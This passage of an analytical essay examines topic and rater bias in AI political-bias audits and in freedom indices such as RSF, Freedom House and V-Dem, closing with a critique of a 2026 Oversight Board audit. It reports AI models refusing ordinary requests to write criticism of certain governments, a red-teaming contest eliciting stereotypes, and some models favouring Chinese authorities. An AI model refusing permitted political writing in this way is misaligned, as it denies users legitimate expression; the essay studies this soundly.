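The search terms required every article to mention both countries, so the US list has a lot of foreign policy but nothing on abortion, race or immigration. Lim and Röttger's list is a good choice for an audit about rivalry between the two countries, but a poor one for an audit of American domestic politics.

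An audit with a broad source of topics can also be biased if it scores the answers for only one side's faults, as CEIAS did. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew 1,200 questions from news stories on a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls, covering subjects from technology and crime to sport. They scored the answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States, but not for American propaganda or hostility to China. They found more of both faults in DeepSeek-R1's answers than in those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They also used o3-mini to write and translate the questions, so one of the two models they compared was also used to make the test.

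### Asking local people

Auditors can also ask people in each country what to test. These people may do anything from helping to word the questions to choosing the subjects, and how much they decide matters for topic selection bias.

*CIVICS* (2024) is a set of statements in several languages on immigration, LGBTQI rights, social welfare, surrogacy and disability rights. Native speakers helped write the statements, and the researchers avoided automatic translation. The models tested on them refused most often on LGBTQI rights and immigration. Their answers about immigration varied more in Turkish and Italian than in English, which an English-only audit would have missed. But a native speaker can make a statement about surrogacy sound natural without considering it an important topic in their country.

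*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses less local input than its title might suggest. Its researchers, from the company Enkrypt AI, wrote the topics themselves and used the same 11 themes, such as honesty and competence, for India and the United States. They asked models which of two sentences was more plausible when the sentences differed only in the politician or party named. Using the same themes makes the two countries easier to compare, but it assumes that the same questions matter in Indian and American politics. For India, the researchers included only three nationally known parties, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models treat regional parties.

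A project led by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave local people more control over the topics. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tried to get four models to produce stereotypes. Before the tests, each country's group voted for the three kinds of bias that worried it most.

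The votes differed in ways an outside auditor might not have predicted. India's group put caste first, although caste was not on the organisers' list. South Korea's group added physical appearance, which was in the American benchmark IMDA started from but not in IMDA's own list of nine categories. China's group prioritised national identity, and its examples were mostly about how Westerners see Chinese people.

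IMDA then merged the nominations into five categories for the tests, one of which covered anything unique to a country. Another, which combined national identity with geography, accounted for 22.6% of the biased answers that the judges accepted, but this figure does not separate answers about Western views of China from those about city-dwellers' views of villagers. Participants also earned bonus points for covering more categories, so the percentages partly reflect the rules of the contest.

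The project tested stereotypes rather than political positions, but its voting method would also work for an audit of values or restrictions. IMDA held a larger event in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), that event tested whether AI apps leak data, so it did not extend the earlier list of biases.

### State media and missing records

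Lim and Röttger used Chinese media only for topics about the United States, so China's lack of press freedom is less of a problem for their design than it might seem. The Chinese government may help to set the agenda, but state media have little reason to hide a rival's problems, and gun violence is a fair subject for an audit whoever suggested it. The same outlets would be a very poor source of topics about China.

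State editors could still distort the list by leaving out American stories that would remind readers of censored subjects at home, such as protest movements or presidential term limits. An auditor could check for this by drawing a second list of American topics from a country with a freer press, such as India or Brazil, and comparing the results.

Some countries have no suitable record. If a parliament passes nearly everything unanimously, the auditor has no party differences to compare with a model's answers. There may be no independent newspapers, and people may be afraid to share their conversations with chatbots. The auditor can instead use foreign newspapers, media run by exiles, or archives of censored material like the one that Qiu and colleagues used for China. These sources tend to concentrate on a government's worst actions, so they suit an audit of forbidden subjects better than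 an audit of how a model discusses the country in general. But leaving the country out would also bias a global audit, because none of its topics could be selected.

### Translation

Translation can change a topic even when the auditor keeps the same list. In Lim and Röttger's study, the issue with the largest language effect was "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". In English, "influence campaign" suggests covert manipulation. The Chinese version is closer to "China's movement for influence abroad", which sounds much less accusatory, so the models' more positive answers in Chinese may come partly from the wording. "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" has a similar problem, because the Chinese phrase suggests the art of ruling a country well.

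This weakens comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models, since every model received the same Chinese phrase. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor could have several translators work independently and check whether the result changes between versions. Native speakers could also write new questions on the same issue, as they did for *CIVICS*, but then the questions would no longer match exactly across languages.

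### Disagreement within a country

A country's press or a panel of its experts cannot represent everyone who lives there. Lim and Röttger pooled articles from Fox News and NPR, whose editors would probably disagree about which stories about China matter most. An outlet that publishes more about China has more influence on the clusters because it contributes more articles. An auditor could draw a separate list from each outlet and report whether the models' scores change, which would show whether results from an "American" list depend on the outlet used.

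Voting can also hide minority concerns. None of the nine groups in IMDA's project put sexual orientation or disability among its top three, although the Indonesian participants described perceptions in their society linking LGBT people with AIDS and immorality. With an average of six experts per country, a concern that affects a small minority could easily lose the vote. Organisers could reserve some nominations for people from minority groups, or let political opponents each nominate a share of the topics.

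## What press-freedom and democracy indices learned about bias

Organisations that rank countries by freedom have faced complaints about their questions and their experts for about fifty years. Their rankings are expert indices, in which selected experts fill in a questionnaire about each country and the publisher turns the answers into a score. Sanyal and Arora (2022), in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, estimate that World Bank indicators built partly from these indices account for 18% to 20% of a country's credit rating. The Oversight Board's audit of AI models also relies on Freedom House's ratings. Because the scores are used in these ways, researchers have tested the indices for bias, and some publishers have developed ways to reduce it.

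### How Reporters Without Borders builds its index

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris group that defends journalists, has published its World Press Freedom Index since 2002. According to The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*, RSF scores 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100. It counts abuses against journalists and media outlets, and sends a questionnaire in 23 languages to journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. RSF uses both to score five equally weighted indicators (political, legal, economic, sociocultural and safety).

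Within an indicator, every question has equal weight, so a question counts for more if its indicator has fewer questions. If one indicator had 10 questions and another had 40, each question in the first would have four times the weight of each in the second.

RSF writes the questions and selects the people who answer them. Pistolesi reports 123 questions in 2022, and Rajpurohit (2023), in *Press freedom index*, counted 117 questions and sub-questions a year later. RSF told Rajpurohit that it had close to ten respondents per country, about 1,800 in all. DW Akademie, the training arm of Germany's public broadcaster, reported some years ago that RSF said 20% of its income came from public institutions.

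The current questions date from a redesign in 2022. The earlier version had 87 questions on six criteria, such as pluralism and self-censorship, alongside RSF's record of violence against journalists. RSF worked on the new version with seven experts from universities and the media, according to infoDOCKET's *Reporters Without Borders Releases 2022 Edition of World Press Freedom Index* (2022).

That year the United Kingdom rose from 33rd to 24th. Press Gazette's *World Press Freedom Index 2022* (2022) urged caution with such comparisons, because British journalists may have become freer relative to others or the new questions may have suited Britain better. Scoring the same year with both questionnaires would separate the two explanations, much as CAISI retested older DeepSeek models after lengthening its list.

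The redesign also makes RSF's main finding for 2026 harder to interpret. ReliefWeb's *2026 RSF Index* (2026) reports that the average score is the lowest in 25 years and that more than half of all countries are now in the two worst categories. The legal indicator fell most, and the United States dropped seven places, according to UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026). Comparisons with 2025 are fairly safe, but the 25-year comparison uses scores based on two different sets of questions.

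### How Freedom House scores a country

Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, has rated countries since 1972. Its checklist has 25 questions, 10 on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, and each question is worth 0 to 4 points. Freedom House can also subtract up to 4 points for forced demographic change, such as ethnic cleansing.

At Freedom House, an analyst drafts the scores from news articles, academic work, reports by other organisations and local contacts, then defends them at a regional meeting with staff and outside advisers (Freedom House, 2026). The staff make the final decision. The 2026 edition involved 134 analysts and 28 advisers.

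Reviewers start from last year's score and normally change it only if an event during the year justifies it. This rule stops a country's score from jumping when a stricter analyst takes over, but it also means that a score that was wrong to begin with can stay wrong for years.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) states that no government money went into the report, whose donors include Google, Meta and the Dutch Postcode Lottery. But Royce, in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, calculates that the US government supplied 38% of the organisation's funding in 1991–92 and 92% in 2020–21. Both claims can be true, since Royce's figures cover the whole organisation rather than a single report. Funding the report separately is a useful safeguard, although staff may still worry about offending the organisation's main funder.

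### What the critics object to

Critics often charge that the indices measure a Western idea of freedom. Freedom House openly assumes that people are freest in liberal democracies. Its *FAQ* responds that its indicators come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that people in every region want these rights. That is a good reply to the claim that free elections matter only to Westerners, but it does not explain why Freedom House's 25 questions, with their weights, are the best summary of the Declaration. *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), in the French magazine Conflits, values RSF's work as a watchdog but calls for more local indicators in its ranking.

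Some Western conservatives also object to the questions. The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* argues that Freedom House treats disputed policies on immigration, labour relations and abortion as matters of human rights, and that conservative parties therefore lose points for ordinary political positions. The parties themselves disagree about whether a strict asylum law violates a right or expresses a policy choice.

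Critics have complained about RSF's funding and secrecy. World Politics Review's *The Reporters Without Borders Press Freedom Index* asked whether the ranking was "EU propaganda" and objected that RSF had published no detailed report explaining it. The government-owned Philippine News Agency has reported similar complaints about transparency.

In 2022 India's information minister, Anurag Thakur, rejected RSF's ranking for its "very low sample size", its "questionable and non-transparent" method, and the small weight it gave to the fundamentals of democracy. A government think tank had claimed that RSF relied on about 150 correspondents, fewer than one per country. RSF told Rajpurohit that this figure was "totally made up".

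Sanyal and Arora make a more detailed case in a paper for the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council. The paper does not represent the government's views. They object that the indices' publishers don't explain how they choose experts. Freedom House does publish names and affiliations, but in 2026 it did so for fewer than 90 of its 134 analysts. Some of the others may need anonymity for their safety.

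They also argue that the choice of questions drives the results. If an index asked whether citizens elect the head of state, monarchies such as Norway and the Netherlands would lose points. They are right, but one question has a limited effect. If Freedom House added a 26th question, a country that scored 100 on the existing 25 and zero on the new one would still have about 96% of the points.

Their other example is a measure of direct popular votes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. India and the United States score zero on it, below Cuba and Belarus. However, V-Dem uses this measure in its participation index, not in its Liberal Democracy Index, on which India fell from 0.567 in 2013 to 0.357 in 2021.

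Sanyal and Arora object that Freedom House arbitrarily rated India "Partly Free" in 2022, the same status it had during the Emergency of the 1970s, when the government jailed opponents and censored the press. This objection is weaker, because "Partly Free" covers a very wide range of scores. But the label exaggerates small differences. Under Freedom House's conversion table, two more points for civil liberties would have made India "Free".

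They are more persuasive about some of the evidence. Between 2018 and 2022, Freedom House lowered India's score for the political rights of minorities and other groups from 3 to 2. One of its reports noted that Muslims won 5% of seats in the lower house in 2019, although they make up 14% of the population. This may support a low score, but it does not support lowering the score, because Muslims won 27 seats in 2019, up from 22 at the previous election.

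Sanyal and Arora want Indian think tanks to produce their own indices, and Inclusion's *Rethinking Global Indices* describes an Indian centre that plans to build new frameworks. China's government already publishes regular reports on human rights in the United States that focus heavily on gun violence, racism and poverty. Like the scorecards of rival American interest groups, these reports show which subjects the other side would have chosen. They would be more useful if their publishers asked the same questions about their own countries.

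### Testing raters for a consistent slant

*Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy* (Bollen and Paxton, 2000) tested whether individual raters made consistent errors. It used eight measures of democracy from three raters, covering 1972 to 1988. Raymond Gastil rated political rights and civil liberties for Freedom House, and Leonard Sussman rated print and broadcast freedom there. Arthur Banks, an academic, supplied the other four measures.

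Bollen and Paxton split each rating into three parts:

rating = (weight × the country's real democracy) + (weight × the rater's slant) + random error

Each rater had supplied at least two measures, which made it possible to estimate the rater's slant. If both of Gastil's ratings of a country are higher than the other raters' measures would predict, and this happens for many countries, the likely cause is Gastil's slant. In every year, the model that included slants fitted the data better than the one without them.

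The slants were usually modest, explaining roughly 10% of the variation in several measures, but they explained nearly 40% of the variation in Banks's rating of how competitive nominations were. About 94% of the variation in Gastil's political rights ratings reflected the democracy they were supposed to measure.

Bollen and Paxton then checked which countries benefited. The table gives some of their estimates for 1980, in standard deviations of each rater's slant. A positive number means the rater scored countries with that trait too generously, after allowing for their other traits.

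| Type of country | Gastil | Sussman | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marxist-Leninist | −0.88 | −0.72 | +0.82 |
| Monarchy | +1.13 | +0.39 | −0.89 |
| Mainly Catholic | +0.54 | +0.67 | +0.16 |

Gastil rated communist countries harshly and monarchies generously, while Banks did the opposite. Sussman's estimate for monarchies and Banks's for Catholic countries could be due to chance. Bollen and Paxton suggest that raters are kinder to countries they feel closer to. The amount of news coverage a country received had no consistent effect, although Bollen and Paxton did not test whether the coverage was favourable.

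These results describe individual raters from decades ago, and Freedom House has changed a great deal since. In *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, reposted by Almendron, the political scientist Sarah Bush explains that Gastil produced the early ratings almost alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. He said he relied on "hunches and intuitions". A team took over the ratings in 1990.

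### Testing for kindness to allies

In a 2016 article, Steiner tested whether Freedom House favours countries with close ties to the United States. He compared its ratings with those of several other democracy indices and checked whether indicators of ties to the United States explained the differences. If Freedom House rates a country higher than the other indices do, and this happens mostly with American allies, politics is a likely reason.

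Steiner found strong and consistent evidence of such a bias before 1988. The estimates from 1989 on were less consistent but still in the same direction. Most of the later data end in 2000, so they are weak evidence about today's ratings. The pattern could also arise if Freedom House were more accurate than its rivals and the United States were friendlier to countries that really are democratic, but Steiner thought this was unlikely to explain all of it.

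Bush also found that countries aligned with US foreign policy tended to score better with Freedom House than in Polity, a measure of democracy popular with academics. Neither study directly estimated the size of the bias, so Royce, who works at HSE University in Moscow, tried to, using data from 1972 to 2018. He built a measure of democracy from two parts of Polity and a measure of American attitudes from UN votes and arms transfers. The effect of American attitudes on Freedom House's ratings was 47% as large as the effect of democracy itself, and 67% as large from 2014 to 2018.

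Royce's figures probably overstate the bias, because he treats his version of Polity as the truth. Freedom House also measures religious freedom, independent courts and other liberties that Polity covers poorly or not at all. If American allies do better on these, Royce's method counts the difference as favouritism. He also rejected V-Dem as a benchmark partly because he found its results implausible. In 2024, for example, V-Dem gave Qatar 8 out of 100 for liberal democracy and Russia 6. Choosing a benchmark by its results makes it easier to confirm what one already believes.

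### Why agreement between indices is weak evidence

Defenders of the indices can point out that different publishers usually reach similar conclusions. Lee Becker, Tudor Vlad and Nancy Nusser compared press-freedom measures in 2007, and Becker and Vlad continued the work. The European Journalism Observatory reports that they correlated the rankings by RSF, Freedom House and IREX, an American organisation that supports media abroad, and found them highly reliable.

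Reliability is a good sign, because it makes it unlikely that the rankings are mostly noise or one person's prejudice. But raters who share a slant will agree with each other because of it. Suppose that two indices each add up a country's true freedom, a slant they share and an error of their own, all unrelated to one another. The true differences between countries have a variance of 1, and each index's own error has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between the indices is then:

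(1 + variance of the shared slant) / (1.25 + variance of the shared slant)

A shared slant increases agreement between the indices but makes them less accurate. Without one, they correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.89 with the truth. With a shared slant that has a variance of 0.5, the first correlation rises to 0.86 and the second falls to 0.76.

Gastil and Sussman worked at Freedom House at the same time and could discuss their ratings. Bollen and Paxton's estimates for 1979 to 1981 imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two men's biases. Anyone who checked Gastil's ratings against Sussman's would have found that they agreed on the countries where both were wrong.

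Comparing raters who have less in common helps, but only with biases they don't share. If Gastil and Banks had both overrated countries with familiar Western institutions, Bollen and Paxton's model could have treated that error as real democracy. Bollen and Paxton acknowledge that there is no "gold standard" for checking the ratings. Steiner uses the other indices as his benchmark, so he leaves open whether all the indices share a Western bias.

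Press-freedom measures have a similar problem. Becker and Vlad's *What We Have Learned Recently About Country-Level Measures of Media Freedom* points out that both the RSF and Freedom House measures come from media advocacy. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Characteristics of Media Systems*, Becker and Vlad added public opinion data to their tests. These data come from people the measures' publishers did not select, although residents of a heavily censored country may not know what their newspapers leave out.

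### How V-Dem corrects for strict and lenient raters

V-Dem has the most developed remedies for bias in the answers. For each question about a country, it usually seeks at least five experts, many of whom live there or come from there. Averaging the answers of five independent raters reduces the variance due to their individual errors to a fifth of that with one rater, but it doesn't remove any error they all share.

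Experts can also use the same scale differently. One may give a 2 out of 4 for an occasional arrest of a journalist, while another gives a 3. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model in which each expert has their own cut-off points between scores. In simplified form:

chance that an expert gives a score of k or lower = Φ(cut-off for k − reliability × true level)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A strict expert has high cut-offs, so a country must be freer to earn the same score. An expert whose scores closely follow the true level has high reliability and therefore more influence on the result.

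To estimate the cut-offs, V-Dem needs experts to score some of the same cases. It asks some experts to rate additional countries, which is called bridging. It also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries that many experts score. Because everyone reads the same description, any difference in the scores must come from the experts.

Suppose that Ana rates only country X and Bo rates only country Y on how safely journalists can criticise the government. Both also score three vignettes:

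| Case | Ana | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vignette 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Country X | 2 | – |
| Country Y | – | 3 |

Bo scores every vignette one point higher than Ana, so his 3 is equivalent to her 2. X and Y are therefore tied, although the raw scores put Y ahead. V-Dem's model makes the same kind of correction, but uses probabilities instead of subtracting a whole point.

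Now suppose that Bo is generally as strict as Ana but favours Y's government. He rates the vignettes 1, 2 and 3, as she does, but gives Y a 3 when it deserves a 2. His vignette ratings don't show this bias, because the vignettes describe invented countries that he doesn't favour. Steiner looked for this kind of favouritism.

Bridging can catch it if Ana also rates Y and gives it a 2. But if Ana and every other expert who rates Y share Bo's sympathy, their scores will agree and the model will accept them. V-Dem would need raters with different loyalties. Bollen and Paxton similarly suggest that panels with diverse orientations and experiences might reduce bias.

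### Replacing opinions with facts

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng started a dispute about whether the experts who rate countries for democracy indices had become too pessimistic. Those indices showed democracy declining around the world. Little and Meng looked at indicators that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a recent global decline. They suggested that experts' standards might have changed, perhaps because of constant media warnings about democracy.

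This explanation only works if experts have become stricter over time, because an expert who is always harsh produces low scores but not falling ones. V-Dem's vignettes could help test this if experts scored the same descriptions again every few years. Since the descriptions would stay the same, an invented country's score falling from 3 in 2012 to 2 today would mean that the experts had changed.

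Defenders of expert ratings replied that the factual indicators miss much of what has changed. A government can take over television stations, weaken the courts and harass its critics without winning a larger share of elections. If leaders now undermine democracy mainly in these ways, the number of elections that governments lose will look stable while the experts correctly report a decline. Freedom House can also tie most changes in its scores to particular events, although a pessimistic analyst may look harder for bad events than for good ones.

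Factual indicators do not remove all bias, because someone still has to choose which facts to count. Royce distrusts experts' ratings, but also criticises an index that the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen built from voter turnout and the share of votes for parties outside government, because it cannot distinguish a popular ruling party from one that rigged the election. Bollen and Paxton also warn that turnout reflects many things unrelated to democracy. Replacing experts' opinions with facts reduces the bias in the answers but makes the choice of questions more important, because there is no longer an expert who can take account of something the questionnaire missed.

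### Letting people assess their own country

The African Media Barometer gives local people more control. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, developed it with the Media Institute of Southern Africa. A panel from a country's media and civil society discusses the state of its media, and each member then scores a list of indicators anonymously. The indicators draw on African declarations about free expression, so a government can't easily dismiss them as foreign.

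Other indices give local people less control. According to The Communication Initiative, IREX's Media Sustainability Index had 10 to 14 experts score 40 indicators and discuss them in a panel, but IREX staff also scored every indicator and set the final result. Freedom House's former press index had one expert score 23 indicators before the result was decided at regional meetings.

Self-assessment makes countries harder to compare. A panel in Namibia might give its own media a 3 for conditions that a panel in Kenya would give a 2, and the difference would go unnoticed because no one rates both countries. The organisers could fix this by giving both panels the same vignettes to score. Fear would be harder to correct for, since people who still have to live under a repressive government may soften their scores even when they vote anonymously.

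### Bias in answers and bias in questions

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters per question | Individual errors in answers | Errors the raters share |
| Rater model with vignettes | General strictness or leniency | Favouritism towards a particular country |
| Raters who score several countries | Strictness, and some favouritism | Favouritism the raters share |
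| Counts of events | Opinion in the answers | The choice of which events to count |
| An outside committee to revise questions | The publisher's control of the questions | The committee's own priorities |
| Several indices for different ideas of democracy | Dependence on one definition | Users who pick the index that suits them |
| Local panels using regional standards | Outsiders' control of questions and answers | Differences between panels |

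Remedies for biased answers are better developed than remedies for biased questions. V-Dem can estimate how strict a rater is and adjust the score, and researchers can check for a slant towards allies. Remedies for biased questions mostly change who chooses the questions, without measuring how much the choice affected the result. RSF's committee of seven, for instance, came from universities and the media, so it did not include the governments and parties that complain about the ranking.

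Freedom House has released scores for every question since 2013, so publishers or anyone else could repeat Walgrave and colleagues' experiment on voting-advice tools and see how a country's score changes with the list of questions. For example, India's total fell from 77 to 66 between 2018 and 2022, with lower scores on ten questions and no change on the other 15. On those ten questions alone, India fell from 83% of the available points to 55%, while on the other 15 it stayed at 73%.

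Either list would be a blatant selection, so drawing questions at random is a fairer test. Over repeated random draws of 12 of the 25 questions, India's score would fall by an average of 11 percentage points, with a standard deviation of three. Its decline therefore does not depend on a few questions. But all 25 come from Freedom House, so random draws cannot reveal a slant in the whole list. Measuring that would require giving the same experts a second checklist written by people who reject the first.

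## An audit that relies on freedom ratings: the Oversight Board's 2026 study

Freedom House's ratings also helped determine what one AI audit tested. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published a restriction audit that tested whether AI models extend national bans on criticising leaders to people who live elsewhere. The Board has 20 members from different countries and professions, and Meta funds it through a trust that the company does not control.

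### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

In March 2026 the Board sent English requests from an internet address in Australia to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It used seven templates. Two were requests for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were requests for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were requests for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

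In each of ten jurisdictions, each template had four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The Board sent every request five times, for a total of 14,000. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 answers.

A reply counted as a refusal if it declined or dodged the task, or if it offered praise or neutral text instead of criticism. Software scored the replies, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 97% of 390 previously unseen replies, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

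The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the five jurisdictions that the Board classed as restrictive (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and 14% for the five it classed as permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other templates showed no such gap. The models refused 92% of the violent requests for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones. They refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, so an audit that counted only those refusals would have found no difference between the groups.

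The models also differed widely. The Board gives these refusal rates for critical material in its text:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Testing only the last three would have produced almost no finding. Google's two models are at opposite ends of the range, so even the developer's name is a poor predictor of a model's result.

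The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" as shorthand for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's own test, that model scored 94% for even-handedness and refused only 3% of requests. Anthropic asked about American politics and used its own system prompt, so the two audits differ in more than their topics. Still, a reader who saw only Anthropic's results would not guess that the same model refuses most requests to criticise certain foreign governments.

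### What the opinions show

The opinion templates also worked as a small value audit. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The Board scored the second answer as favourable to the government.

That scoring is doubtful, because warning someone that they might be arrested for protesting is not praise for the authorities. Of the 232 answers that there was no good reason to protest in a restrictive place, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places.

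DeepSeek's answers about China look more like real favouritism. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers favoured the Chinese authorities, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey favoured the Turkish authorities, so its answers do not favour every restrictive government.

### Law and type of regime

The Board wanted to know whether laws against criticising the authorities predict refusals. To count as restrictive, a jurisdiction needed such a law and evidence that the authorities enforce it. The Board also took only places that Freedom House rates "not free", both in its main report and in its report on internet freedom. Permissive places had no such law or hardly enforced it, and Freedom House rates all five "free". That leaves two kinds of country out:

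| | Rated free | Rated not free |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces laws against criticising authorities | None tested | Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey |
| Has no such law, or rarely enforces it | Chile, Japan, Taiwan, UK, US | None tested |

All the restrictive places in the study are also unfree, and all the permissive ones are also free. Spain fits neither group, because its courts have convicted people of insulting the crown, yet Freedom House rates it free. Without places like Spain, the results cannot show whether models respond to the law or to something else about these regimes, such as their reputation for jailing dissidents. Collecting more answers about the same ten places would not help.

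The study also used Freedom House's free expression scores as a proxy for whether a country actively enforces its laws. A government can score badly for other reasons, such as owning the television stations, so even this measure of enforcement partly reflects the type of regime.

Accounts of the study differ on the role of the ratings. Board member Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the Board chose the restrictive countries for their laws and that the ratings "confirmed" the choice. In the Reuters story *Meta Oversight Board finds top AI models less likely to criticize repressive*, Singh (2026) reports that the Board split the jurisdictions using Freedom House's rankings. The Board's summary refers to "repressive regimes", as measured by Freedom House. The sample is the same in each account, but the claim changes from one about laws to one about regimes, and the evidence fits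 the claim about regimes better.

Freedom House's possible favouritism towards American allies probably matters little here. Turkey belongs to NATO and Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, but both are in the restrictive group. Favouritism would matter more in an audit that included countries close to the cutoff between two ratings.

Two of the ten places, Turkey and Taiwan, fit the legal explanation poorly. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers attacking President Erdogan. Both models refused most or all of the flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

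### The Taiwan case

Taiwan protects free speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, higher than that of one restrictive jurisdiction. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4's result is easy to calculate. The design allows 40 requests for critical material per jurisdiction, with two templates for each of four targets and five repeats of each request.

| Places | Refusals by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate |
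|---|---|---|
| Chile, Japan, UK and US | 12 of 160 | 7.5% |
| Taiwan | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| All five permissive places | 31 of 200 | 15.5% |
| All five restrictive places | – | 59% |

The gap between the groups is about 43 percentage points with Taiwan in the permissive group and would be about 51 without it. If all five permissive places had been like Taiwan, the gap would be about 11 points. The gap therefore depends heavily on which permissive places the auditor picks, even when the model, wording and scoring stay the same.

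The Board also published a table comparing each model's refusal rates for Taiwan and the other permissive places, but five models' rates are probably mislabelled. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, while according to the text, the model refused no request for critical material. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro, both DeepSeek models and GPT-5.2 also differ from the text. All five would match if the rates were reassigned among the models. Judging by their order, both Claude rows are in the right place, and Sonnet's matches the text.

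The average refusal rate over all ten models does not depend on the labels. It is 23.5% for Taiwan and about 11% for the other four permissive places. Without Taiwan, the Board could have reported that models refuse about three times as often for restrictive places, instead of more than twice as often. Including Taiwan weakened the headline result, which is some evidence that the Board did not pick places to get a dramatic one.

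The Board does not explain why Taiwan stands out. The requests were for criticism of Taiwan's government, including President Lai Ching-te, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five flyers about Lai. Beijing has no reason to suppress such criticism, so its censorship rules are unlikely to explain the refusals. Claude may be cautious about any subject connected with the dispute between China and Taiwan, whichever side the criticism would help.

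### How far ten places can take the finding

The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat each jurisdiction as a single observation and rank the ten by refusal rate, the five restrictive ones rank first to fourth and sixth. Only two of the 252 possible sets of five ranks would put the restrictive group this high or higher, so the probability of this happening by chance is 0.8%.

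In the Board's statistical model, which also allows for differences between jurisdictions, models and targets, the estimated odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant answers) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1 is very wide for a study with thousands of answers, but that width is appropriate because the comparison rests on only ten places.

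However, this interval covers only chance error, not the effect of picking the places by hand. The Board chose restrictive jurisdictions that are "well represented in content moderation discourse", meaning places already well known for restricting speech. Models learn from public text, so they are probably more likely to know about Thailand's laws protecting its king than about similar laws in a country that journalists rarely mention. If so, the Board's selection favored places where models refuse most, and 34% overstates the rate for restrictive countries in general. Testing lesser-known countries would settle this.

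The same 14,000 requests could have covered fifty jurisdictions, with one request for each combination of model, template and target. For a claim about restrictive countries as a whole, the extra countries would be more useful than the repeated requests.

The Board acknowledges most of these limits. It selected the jurisdictions deliberately, used few prompts and does not claim to know the cause of the refusals. It also warns that its results apply only to the model versions it tested, and the developers have since released newer ones.

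### What the models knew about the user

Because the Board sent its requests from Australia, it concludes that models apply countries' speech restrictions outside those countries. This is the weakest part of its argument, because none of the templates mentioned Australia. The request for a flyer, for example, began with the statement that there was a protest in Thailand. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison for handing out the flyer.

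Some refusals mention this danger. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to criticise King Vajiralongkorn "in a way that could put people at risk". The Board rightly points out that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Several models, for instance, claimed to have rules against criticising any world leader and then wrote flyers about Donald Trump. But the study's design cannot rule out concern for the user's safety as a reason for the refusals.

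Adding a sentence such as "I live in Brisbane and the protest is here" to half the requests would test the Board's conclusion. If the refusals continued, the models would be applying Thai law to Australians. If they mostly stopped, the models would be treating people in Thailand differently, which raises the separate question of whether adults there should decide for themselves what risks to take.

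### Human rights law as the standard

Any restriction audit needs a standard for judging which refusals are wrong. The Board uses international human rights law, which strongly protects political speech and does not permit laws that punish criticism of the authorities. It also relies on United Nations principles under which companies should try to respect human rights when national law conflicts with them. On this view, a model that declines to criticise a king because his country forbids it is extending the reach of an illegitimate law.

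This standard has an advantage over the auditor's own taste because the Board can say who treats the topic as sensitive (the governments that prosecute critics) and why a refusal matters, and anyone can check its reasoning against published texts. But a ban on punishing speech does not obviously oblige a private company to write it for someone. The Board replies that many products run on the same few models, so one model's refusals can limit expression in all of them. Readers who reject this argument can still object to the unequal treatment, since a model that writes flyers against one head of state has no general policy against writing such flyers.

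The Board asks companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish policies for handling those requests, and tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer.

### Responses from critics and developers

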